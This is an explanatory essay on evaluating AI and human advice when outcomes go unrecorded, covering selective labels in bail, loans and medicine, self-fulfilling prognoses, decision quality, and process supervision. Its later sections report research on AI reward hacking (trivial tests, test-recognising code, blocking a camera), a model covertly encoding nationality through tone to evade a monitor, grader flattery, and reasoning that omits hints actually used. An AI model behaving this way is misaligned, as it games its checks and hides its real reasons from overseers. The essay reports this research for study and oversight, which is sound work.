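An overseer who knows how ill each patient was can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting. Each patient counts as 1 divided by the chance that a patient like them got the option they got. Mild cases had a 20% chance of treatment, so each treated mild case counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients, standing in for four similar patients who went untreated. Each treated severe case counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. For the untreated patients the weights are the other way round:

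treat everyone: (90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000 = 70%

treat no one: (320 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 55%

The same method can estimate the value of other advice rules. The overseer keeps only the patients whose doctors did what the rule recommends, and weights them as before. For the rule "treat only severe cases", this gives an estimated recovery rate of (320 × 1.25 + 200 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000 = 65%, slightly better than the 64% who recovered under the doctors' own decisions.

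The weights are right only if, among patients of the same severity, the doctors' choices were unrelated to how each patient would have fared. This is Holland's independence assumption again, applied within each group. Without a lottery, the overseer has to hope that the records include everything important that the doctors noticed.

### When the records leave out severity

If the records didn't include severity, the overseer would have only the totals. They would know that 290 patients recovered with treatment, but not how the 500 untreated patients would have done with it. If none of them would have recovered, treating everyone would give a 29% recovery rate, and if all of them would have, it would give 79%. By the same reasoning, treating no one would give anything from 35% to 85%. Each range is 50 points wide because half of the relevant outcomes are missing, and more records of the same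 kind wouldn't narrow it.

To narrow these bounds, the overseer has to assume something about the missing outcomes:

| Assumption | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 29% to 79% | 35% to 85% |
| treatment never prevents a recovery | 64% to 79% | 35% to 64% |
| the doctors treated the patients with worse prospects | 58% to 79% | 35% to 70% |
| under the same option, the two groups' recovery rates would differ by at most 20 points | 48% to 68% | 60% to 80% |
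| the two groups' prospects were the same | 58% | 70% |
| (the truth) | 70% | 55% |

Assuming that treatment never prevents a recovery narrows the ranges a lot, but it rules out the harm an overseer may be trying to detect. The assumption that doctors treat the patients with worse prospects is easier to believe, since doctors can say whether they do. But it leaves the two ranges overlapping, so it can't show that treatment works.

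The 20-point limit leads to the wrong answer, even though it seems cautious. Both of its ranges miss the truth, because 82% of the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, 24 points higher than the rate among treated patients. Nobody could detect this mistake from the records.

Chance can sometimes narrow the bounds instead. Suppose a rota sends half the patients to each of two doctors. The first treats every severe case and 40% of the mild ones, and the second treats 60% of the severe cases and none of the mild ones. The totals are the same as before. Of the first doctor's patients, 43% got treatment and recovered, and 30% went untreated, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 43% and 73%. Of the second doctor's patients, 46% recovered untreated and 30% got treatment, so treating no one would give a rate between 46% and 76%.

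Each range is now 30 points wide instead of 50, and the overseer didn't have to assume anything about how the doctors chose. But the narrower ranges are valid only if the rota has nothing to do with how ill the patients are and the doctors don't differ in other ways that affect recovery, such as how well they follow up.

### Bail, loans and jobs

Many records show results for only one of the options. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases them. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. Researchers say such data have selective labels, meaning that the decision determines which outcomes are recorded.

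In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records could show whether the AI was right to refuse a loan that a loan officer had approved, but not whether it was right to approve one the officer had refused.

As with the bail tool in Dane County, the records therefore give only a range for how the AI's errors compare with the officers'. If a needless refusal counts ℓ times as much as a default, the width of the range is:

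width = (1 + ℓ) × share of cases that the human refused and the AI would accept

The two kinds of error also harm different parties. A default costs the lender money, while a needless refusal hurts the applicant, and the lender's data don't show that it was a mistake. A lender that judged an AI only by recorded defaults would ignore the applicants who were wrongly refused.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

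Judges differ in how many defendants they release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used this variation to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers, a method called contraction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to bail in New York City, where cases mostly go to whichever judge is working that day.

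The 2017 working paper of the bail study covers 758,027 defendants. By law, New York's judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that. The comparison then worked as follows:

1. Take the cases of the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of defendants.
2. Rank the released defendants by the algorithm's estimate of their risk, and "detain" the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
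3. Count the missed court dates among the rest. The records have all of them, because the lenient judges really did release these people.
4. Compare the total with what happened under the stricter judges, who saw similar defendants.

The second most lenient fifth of judges detained an extra 6.6% of defendants than the most lenient fifth did, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. With the same number of extra detentions, the algorithm would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. It could have chosen all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the judges' extra detainees came from that group.

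Contraction can only test the effect of adding detentions to those the lenient judges ordered. An algorithm that made every decision would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated these outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. By their estimates, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

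Filling in outcomes this way requires the same independence assumption as the weights in the hospital example. Kleinberg and colleagues use gang tattoos to illustrate how that assumption could fail. If judges can see the tattoos and jail every young defendant who has one, the young defendants they release all lack tattoos. An algorithm without data on tattoos would then underestimate the risk of releasing all young defendants.

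To see how much this could matter, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, missed court dates would fall by about 14% (about 58% of the original reduction), or the number of people in jail would fall by about 19% (about 44% of the original reduction). Much of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and the records show what those people did.

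### What later researchers dispute

One dispute is whether strict and lenient judges differ only in strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example, with 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones, in which the strictest judge is also by far the most accurate. That judge finds 570 of the negligent people and 20 of the careful ones liable, while the most lenient judge finds 330 and 180 liable, respectively.

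Suppose a careful person has a 10% chance of later becoming negligent, which rises to 20% if they are wrongly found liable, and that a finding of liability has no effect on people who were already negligent. The strictest judge then causes 2 extra cases of later negligence and the most lenient judge causes 18. A researcher who compared the two judges would conclude that findings of liability make people more careful, when they actually make some people less careful and no one more careful.

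Contraction has a similar weakness. If the lenient judges were better at spotting hidden risks, their skill would be mistaken for the algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by training a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released. The model predicted behaviour about equally well for defendants whom stricter judges had released, which suggests that the lenient judges had no such advantage.

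*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers (2023)* calls contraction a heuristic and treats the choice of judge as a source of chance variation, like the rota in the hospital example. According to D'Amour, the method Ben-Michael and colleagues used for the Dane County trial also gives tighter bounds than the earlier approach, which compared an algorithm with only the most lenient group. Their method can use one group's records for people who repaid and another group's for people who defaulted.

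Researchers also differ on how many judges make mistakes. In the working paper, the algorithm did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The two results are compatible because 20% is a minimum, but evidence that at least 20% of judges make these mistakes doesn't justify replacing every judge.

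An algorithm that predicts an outcome better than people do may still give worse advice if the decision has other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the law limits what judges may consider, and they warn against extending their argument to sentencing, where judges also weigh factors such as remorse and deterrence. A similar problem affects child-protection hotlines. Some counties use models that predict whether a child will go into foster care, but many children at risk need a different kind of help, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. A call worker may be right to send someone to visit such a child's family even if the child never goes into care.

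The New York estimates also assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, which the Dane County judge did not do. The Dane County tool was harsher than the judge, but this doesn't contradict the New York results, because the two studies tested different algorithms and the New York researchers held the release rate fixed so that their algorithm couldn't be harsher overall.

Bounds are sometimes enough to make a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider an algorithm that makes decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the algorithm's error rate in each group, and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of each decision are. An overseer can sometimes show that another algorithm would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are,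 without assuming anything about why they are missing. Liu and colleagues are still working on applications to real data.

Their results could matter to regulators. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and a company could conclude that its system meets this requirement after testing it only on cases with recorded outcomes.

### A heart model that fails on untested patients

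Accuracy on recorded cases can be badly misleading. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. Doctors can establish this only with an invasive test called catheterisation, so the training data included only patients whom doctors had chosen to test.

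The researchers measured the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the bad outcome than to one who doesn't, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among the tested patients. They did worse than guessing, at 0.38 to 0.48, among untested patients, for whom the outcome was a serious heart problem or death within 30 days.

An invented example shows how selection can reverse a prediction. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 100 have a kind of heart disease that ECGs don't show. Doctors test 50 of those 100 because of their symptoms, and only 18 of the other 900, so 74% of the 68 tested patients have the disease. Of patients with abnormal ECGs, 30% have heart disease, and doctors test 90% of the group whatever their symptoms. A model trained on tested patients would predict a higher risk of heart disease for patients with normal ECGs than for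 those with abnormal ones. But among untested patients, 5% of those with normal ECGs have heart disease, compared with 30% of those with abnormal ones.

The change of outcome could explain part of the drop in the real scores, since some people die within 30 days for other reasons. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, scored 0.31. One would expect this difference if doctors' choices about whom to test had biased the models.

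### Advice that nobody has followed

Weighting requires overlap, meaning every kind of case must have had some chance of each option. In the hospital example, suppose the doctors had treated only 5 of the 500 mild cases. Each of those 5 patients would count as 100. The estimate for treating everyone would then be about as precise as one from a random sample of 20 patients, even though the hospital had treated 405. If the doctors had treated none of the mild cases, the weight would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. The overseer could then conclude only that treating everyone would give between 25% and 75%, even with severity in the records.

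This limitation is serious when the adviser is new. Records are most informative about an AI that recommends what people already do, which a hospital has little reason to buy. Advice that departs from everyone's practice could help or harm patients the most, but the records contain the least evidence about it. The problem gets worse when the AI recommends a series of steps. If doctors took the AI's preferred option half the time at each of ten steps, with each choice independent of the others, only about one patient in 1,000 would have followed its whole plan.

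Some gaps in the records are deliberate. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. No amount of data on released defendants would show how those who are ineligible would behave if released.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with the experts' own judgement. If experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the method treats those refusals as correct. This is often reasonable when training an AI, because the AI would otherwise have to guess about cases it has never seen. But an overseer who used the method to test an AI would mark it wrong wherever it disagreed with the experts' consensus. In their later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because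 they share a bias, and that the records alone can't show whether they do.

Records of inconsistent decisions are more useful to an overseer than records of consistent ones. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* argues that noise in human decisions can take the place of deliberate experiments, because similar people end up with different options. An AI that gives the same advice in every similar case removes this variation if everyone follows it. After a few years, a hospital using such an AI would have many new records, but less overlap than before between the patients who received each option.

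The AI could then seem to confirm its own judgement. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels (2026)* analyses models that determine which outcomes their developers see. In one of its examples, the model accepts only one kind of applicant and all the recorded outcomes are successes. Retraining on those records pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, and any mistakes it makes in rejecting applicants never appear in the records. A bank could prevent this by approving a small random share of the loans that the AI would refuse, although it would lose money on some of them.

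### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

Sometimes acting on advice produces the outcome that later seems to support it. Suppose 20 of 100 comatose patients would wake up if treatment continued, but an AI predicts that each has only a 5% chance of waking up. If the doctors believe the forecast and withdraw life support from everyone, all 100 die. The forecast then looks slightly too optimistic, even though it was far too pessimistic about what would have happened with continued treatment.

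van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients and seem to get more accurate as a result. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With equal numbers of each kind and some invented survival rates, the results might be:

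| | Before the model (all treated) | After (only slow-growing tumours treated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40% | 20% |
| Model's score for telling survivors from non-survivors | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Another 20 in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. This widens the gap between the two groups' survival rates, so the model's score goes up.

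A hospital that also checked calibration, meaning whether the forecast probabilities match what happens, would find that the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. The usual response is to update the model with the new data. The updated model would predict 20%, which matches the results but gives the hospital more reason to withhold the treatment.

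Conversely, if doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and then prevent the attacks, its forecasts will look less accurate than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes, and is therefore useless for deciding whom to treat. So an overseer can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether it is helping or harming patients.

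*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a feedback loop that might last for years. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts patients who have had a stem-cell transplant below 10%, more of them will die because they no longer get ECMO. The technology may improve enough to save them, but the hospital won't find out as long as it follows the model.

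This problem already affects the records that developers use for training. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited their treatment or something else, such as organ failure, happened first. Developers have often counted such patients as failures to recover, so their models mostly learn to predict when doctors will limit treatment.

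*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would weaken the feedback, but the remaining patients are mainly those whose doctors saw a reason to continue treatment, so the estimates could be too optimistic for everyone else. Another precaution is delaying the decision. In the trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors assess the prospects of patients who are still unconscious 72 hours after joining the trial. Until then, they may not withdraw life support just because they expect a poor outcome. This gives some patients time to wake up despite a pessimistic forecast, but the delay can't show what would have happened to those whose treatment ends later.

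Shen and colleagues used expert opinion instead. For each patient with an unknown outcome, three to five experts read a summary of the case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the others. When the researchers trained a model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. Comparing a model's forecasts with the experts' estimates can reveal forecasts that the experts find implausible, but if the model is right and the experts are wrong, nobody can find that out from these records.

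## Can advice be judged by how it was reached?

Trials and records both depend on results. A reviewer can instead examine what the adviser knew, which options it considered and how it compared them. The reviewer can do this before anyone acts, so luck doesn't affect the verdict. The reviewer can also examine the case for the rejected option just as closely. Decision analysts and courts have judged human decisions this way for decades, and some AI developers now train systems on similar judgements.

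### How decision analysts rate a decision

Ronald Howard of Stanford University and others developed decision analysis, a method for choosing under uncertainty, in the 1960s. Decision analysts use "decision quality" to mean how good a choice was given the information, options and aims at the time, regardless of the outcome. SPE's *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, written for petroleum engineers, gives the example of an exploration well that turned out dry even though drilling it was a very good decision.

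Suppose a company can drill a well for $10 million, with a 30% chance of finding oil worth $60 million (invented figures). The expected profit is 0.3 × 60 − 10 = $8 million, so drilling is better than doing nothing, even though 70% of such wells lose $10 million. Poker players call judging a play by how the hand turned out "resulting", and they mean it as a criticism, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026).

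Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, say that people can know whether a decision is good at the time they make it. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016), which comes from their book, asks people to rate six requirements before they decide. A rating of 100% means that further improvement would cost more than it is worth. For the oil well, the ratings might be:

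| Requirement | What the reviewer asks | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate frame | Is this the right question? | 90% |
| Creative alternatives | Are there other options worth considering? | 80% |
| Relevant and reliable information | Would it pay to find out more first? | 40% |
| Clear values and trade-offs | Does the company know what it wants, and what it would give up for it? | 90% |
| Sound reasoning | Does the choice follow from the information and the values? | 95% |
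| Commitment to action | Will people carry it out? | 100% |

The lowest rating sets the quality of the whole decision, so this one scores 40%. Information gets a low rating because the company could have bought a seismic survey for $1 million. If the survey showed for certain whether there was oil, the company would drill only when there was, for an expected profit of 0.3 × (60 − 10) − 1 = $14 million. Skipping the survey therefore cost the company $6 million on average, a mistake it wouldn't have discovered by striking oil.

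The rating can also be made without knowing how the alternative would have turned out, because a reviewer who compares expected profits needs neither option's result. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) gives the unseen alternative as one reason not to judge managers' decisions by results.

But the comparison is only as good as the 30% estimate. If the true chance of oil was 15%, drilling would lose $1 million on average, and a reviewer who knew no more geology than the company might still rate the decision highly. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* says that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. That is almost true by definition if "better" means higher expected value, but if it means higher ratings on a scale like this one, somebody has to check the claim against results.

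### How courts review directors and doctors

Courts usually judge a decision after it has gone badly, and in some areas of law they must look at how the decision-maker reached it. Under the business judgment rule, US judges presume that a company's directors acted in good faith, informed themselves properly and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome this presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the court won't consider whether the decision was wise.

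Two cases from Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, show how courts can judge a decision by how it was reached. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when its shares had been trading below $40. They decided in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without a valuation study. The court found them grossly negligent despite the high price. Disney's directors won their case in 2006, although the company had paid its president about $130 million to leave after 14 months. The courts thought the directors' procedure fell well short of best practice, but not far enough to make them liable.

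Judges explain this restraint by saying that they aren't business experts and can't easily reconstruct what the directors knew. They also argue that directors who had to pay for every failed venture would take too few risks, and that shareholders who own many companies can afford for some ventures to fail.

Courts look more closely at the substance of a doctor's decision than a company's. Medicine has accepted practices to compare a decision with, while a company may face a particular takeover bid only once. Courts ask whether the doctor showed the care and skill of a reasonably competent doctor in the same circumstances, and expert witnesses testify about what such a doctor would have done. In England, *Bolam* (1957) established that doctors aren't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

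*Bolitho* also shows that judging whether a doctor acted acceptably doesn't settle what would have happened if she had acted differently. A doctor negligently failed to come to a two-year-old boy who was struggling to breathe, and the boy suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. But only a breathing tube would have prevented the injury, and the doctor said she wouldn't have inserted one if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that this would have been a defensible choice, so the family lost.

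Neither standard is easy to apply to AI. A hospital that judged an AI's advice against common medical practice would penalize every departure, including the improvements. A standard like the one for directors would allow departures, but an adviser could meet it by keeping thorough records. Since *Van Gorkom*, boards have routinely bought a "fairness opinion" from an investment bank before selling a company, and critics say many do so mainly to protect themselves in court.

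### Forecasters who answered for their reasoning

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested whether people make better judgements when they are held accountable for their reasoning or for their results. The experiment was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015.

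All participants received the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process or on an equal mix of the two. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the participants' written explanations without seeing their probabilities.

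The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The table gives the score of each group's average forecast. The last column shows the probability someone would have to give the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

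| Judged on | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| both | 0.297 | 61% |
| process | 0.330 | 59% |
| nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because its participants weren't randomly assigned from the same pool, used a separate website, and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor score, since an untrained group judged on accuracy scored 0.269.

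The group judged on accuracy extended its lead over the process group as the season went on. The advantage was much smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages, and on one of the two measures it wasn't statistically significant.

The forecasters judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for explanations by people judged on accuracy. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, but the average improvement was no larger when the explanation came from the process group. So the process group's explanations helped more readers but were no more reliable.

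In all three groups, people who reported following the guidelines more often were also more accurate. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to follow them did worst. One explanation is that good forecasters tend to have these habits, but rewarding people for the habits doesn't make them more skilled. Another is that people put more effort into whatever earns them points. Chang and colleagues also concede that different guidelines might have worked better.

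For AI advice, the experiment suggests that an overseer who can see results shouldn't ignore them, and that also asking for good explanations does little to reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence about advice whose results nobody sees, because these forecasters got clear answers to more than 100 questions, and even those judged on process learned how the events turned out.

### Training AI on its reasoning

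AI developers face the same choice when they train a system. They can reward it for its results (outcome supervision) or judge its reasoning or proposed actions without using their eventual results (process supervision). Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued for process supervision in 2022.

One of its examples is an AI that advises a business. Developers could train it on returns, so that it learns to recommend the trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to recommend what a human supervisor, using AI tools, judges beforehand to be good. As a compromise, the supervisor could shortlist options that look about equally good, and a model trained on long-term results could choose among them.

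Ought gives two reasons to prefer the supervisor's judgement. Developers can use it for decisions whose results arrive decades later or not at all, such as government policy. And an AI rewarded for results may learn to manipulate the measurement, for example by making this year's profits look high. Ought compares process supervision with the way engineers came to trust the James Webb Space Telescope. They couldn't launch a hundred telescopes to see how many worked, but they understood each part and how the parts fitted together.

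Process supervision can put companies at a competitive disadvantage. Ought admits that developers can almost always improve a system's score on a given measure by training directly on that measure, and that this approach has repeatedly beaten more structured ones. A reader of Ought's post objected that companies would face strong pressure to give up process supervision. Another reader replied that a system trained only on results may fail in unfamiliar situations, which gives companies a self-interested reason to keep process supervision.

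### Approving each step by foresight

Rewarding good steps isn't enough if the AI also earns rewards for where those steps lead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that separates the two. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose actions that maximise:

reward for this action + expected rewards for everything that follows

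MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's opinion:

reward for this action + the overseer's approval of where it seems to lead

The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action eventually causes. An AI trained this way can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly prepares for later reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

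Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. They rewarded tests for being correct, but not for being thorough. In ordinary training, success in the second step also counted towards the first, and the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. MONA used the same rewards and differed only in not counting success in the second step towards the first. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on separate tests it had never seen.

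In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a second AI penalised any mention of it. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in their blog post about the work, also called *MONA*, that the ordinary model scored nearly 100%, which it could only do by hiding information about nationality in its summaries. The MONA model scored about 70%.

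The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data released for a neural-network version of this game. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%.

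That MONA agent had a perfect overseer, which no hospital or company will have. Heath replaced it with one trained on examples to recognise good and bad moves. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The pilot was small, with at most a few thousand training steps compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

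The overseer has to base approval on foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the summaries began to encode nationality again. They expect the same problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score without explaining why. This makes it hard for an overseer to improve approvals by learning from results, since using the results may bring the cheating back.

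### What MONA costs

An overseer who approves only what makes sense in advance will turn down some excellent advice. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They prove that if the approvals accurately reflect how well an expert would do from each position, the AI will do at least as well as the expert. But they expect it to earn less measured reward than an AI trained the ordinary way, and in 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time.

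The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the loss in capability is much greater. He agrees that MONA removes one incentive for an AI to seek power in the real world, but doubts that an AI trained this way could get much done. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how it tempers its bolts. That may be the right question, but a reviewer can't tell unless they know the project almost as well as the AI does. They would have to recognise this proposal as the useful one among perhaps a million that look similar. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) still rejects MONA mainly for this reason.

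Byrnes also objects that an AI could develop long-term aims anyway. To predict what a reviewer will approve, it has to think about the future, and it might come to care about the future too. Farquhar and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee this won't happen. Byrnes thinks it might happen, whereas he expects the loss of ability in any case.

In the discussion under the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues answer a related worry, that the AI would learn to impress its reviewers instead of doing useful work. In their example, an AI is booking a restaurant table, and a careless reviewer might approve a click on the wrong link but would see the history at the next step and approve going back. Farquhar and colleagues would also let the reviewer see the immediate effect of each action, and make each step larger than a single click. These are good answers for booking a table, but they don't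 show how a reviewer would keep up with the design of an aeroplane, and the experiments with language models had only two steps.

MONA also does nothing about tricks that fit within one step. In some runs of the programming experiment, the model wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think reviewers can catch such tricks more easily than ones that span several steps. But much advice is a single step, such as a recommendation to operate, and the AI still has an incentive to make that recommendation look good.

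### Grading advice against experts' criteria

Reviewers can be more consistent if experts write down in advance what good advice should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does this for health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors wrote criteria for the next reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and another AI checks which ones a reply meets.

Suppose someone describes symptoms of a stroke (the criteria and points here are invented):

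| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | +10 | yes | no |
| Asks when the symptoms began | +6 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | +4 | yes | yes |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 | no | yes |
| Score out of a possible 20 | | 14 (70%) | 2 (10%) |

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI had doctors check some of the AI grader's decisions, and the grader agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. That supports using an AI as the grader, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right. A reply gets no credit for a good idea that no doctor thought of.

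Developers also use such criteria for training. In mathematics they can reward an AI for reaching the correct answer, but most medical advice has no answer they can check so simply. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one AI write criteria for each question, usually with an expert's answer as a guide, and rewarded another for meeting them. On HealthBench questions, the resulting model scored up to about 30% higher than one trained on a single overall rating of each answer. HealthBench also grades by criteria, so this shows that the model learned to meet criteria, including ones it hadn't trained on, but not that patients would do better.

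An AI can learn to please the grader instead of improving its answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes models that began to compliment the user and praise their own answers because this raised their grades. Such flattery is easy to spot, so the researchers were able to add a check that penalised it, but subtler ways of sounding right may not be as easy to detect.

We can work out roughly how much this matters. Suppose a grade is the sum of how sound the advice is and how polished it sounds, and that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves. If a developer picks the advice with the highest grades, then on average:

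gain in soundness = gain in grade × (variance of soundness ÷ variance of grades)

Half of the improvement in grades reflects sounder advice if soundness and polish have equal variance, but only a quarter does if the variance of polish is three times as large. Training can lower that share further, because an AI may discover ways to sound convincing that none of the original advice used.

### Do high grades predict better outcomes?

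The evidence so far is mixed. In the Kenyan trial, care provided with AI got clearly better ratings, but it was not clear that it led to fewer treatment failures. In the Nigerian study, the verdict on the AI depended on which doctors gave the ratings.

Good advice can also fail because of how people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some left out important details when describing the problem, and others didn't use the model's correct suggestions. Testing the models alone would not have revealed these problems.

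The direct test would be to randomise patients between two AI advisers with very different grades. If the better-graded adviser cut treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%, the trial would need about 17,300 patients per group, based on the formula for comparing two rates and before allowing for similarities among patients of the same doctor. But overseers could learn from a few such trials how far to trust grades in the many cases that nobody will test. The trials would need repeating once developers had trained on the grades, because the grades might then stop predicting outcomes.

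### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

The reasoning an AI shows a reviewer may have had little to do with its advice. In the loan experiment, the ordinary model summarised an application from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and wrote that her ratio of debt to income was very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The model then used this difference in tone to approve Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

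The summaries gave the correct income and expenses and never mentioned nationality, so checking those facts wouldn't have exposed the bias. The monitor saw everything the model wrote and almost never objected. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still kept nationality out of the text and signalled it through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. If so, an AI can hide its reasons even when nobody has punished it for stating them.

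The reasoning an AI writes out before it answers can be incomplete in the same way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

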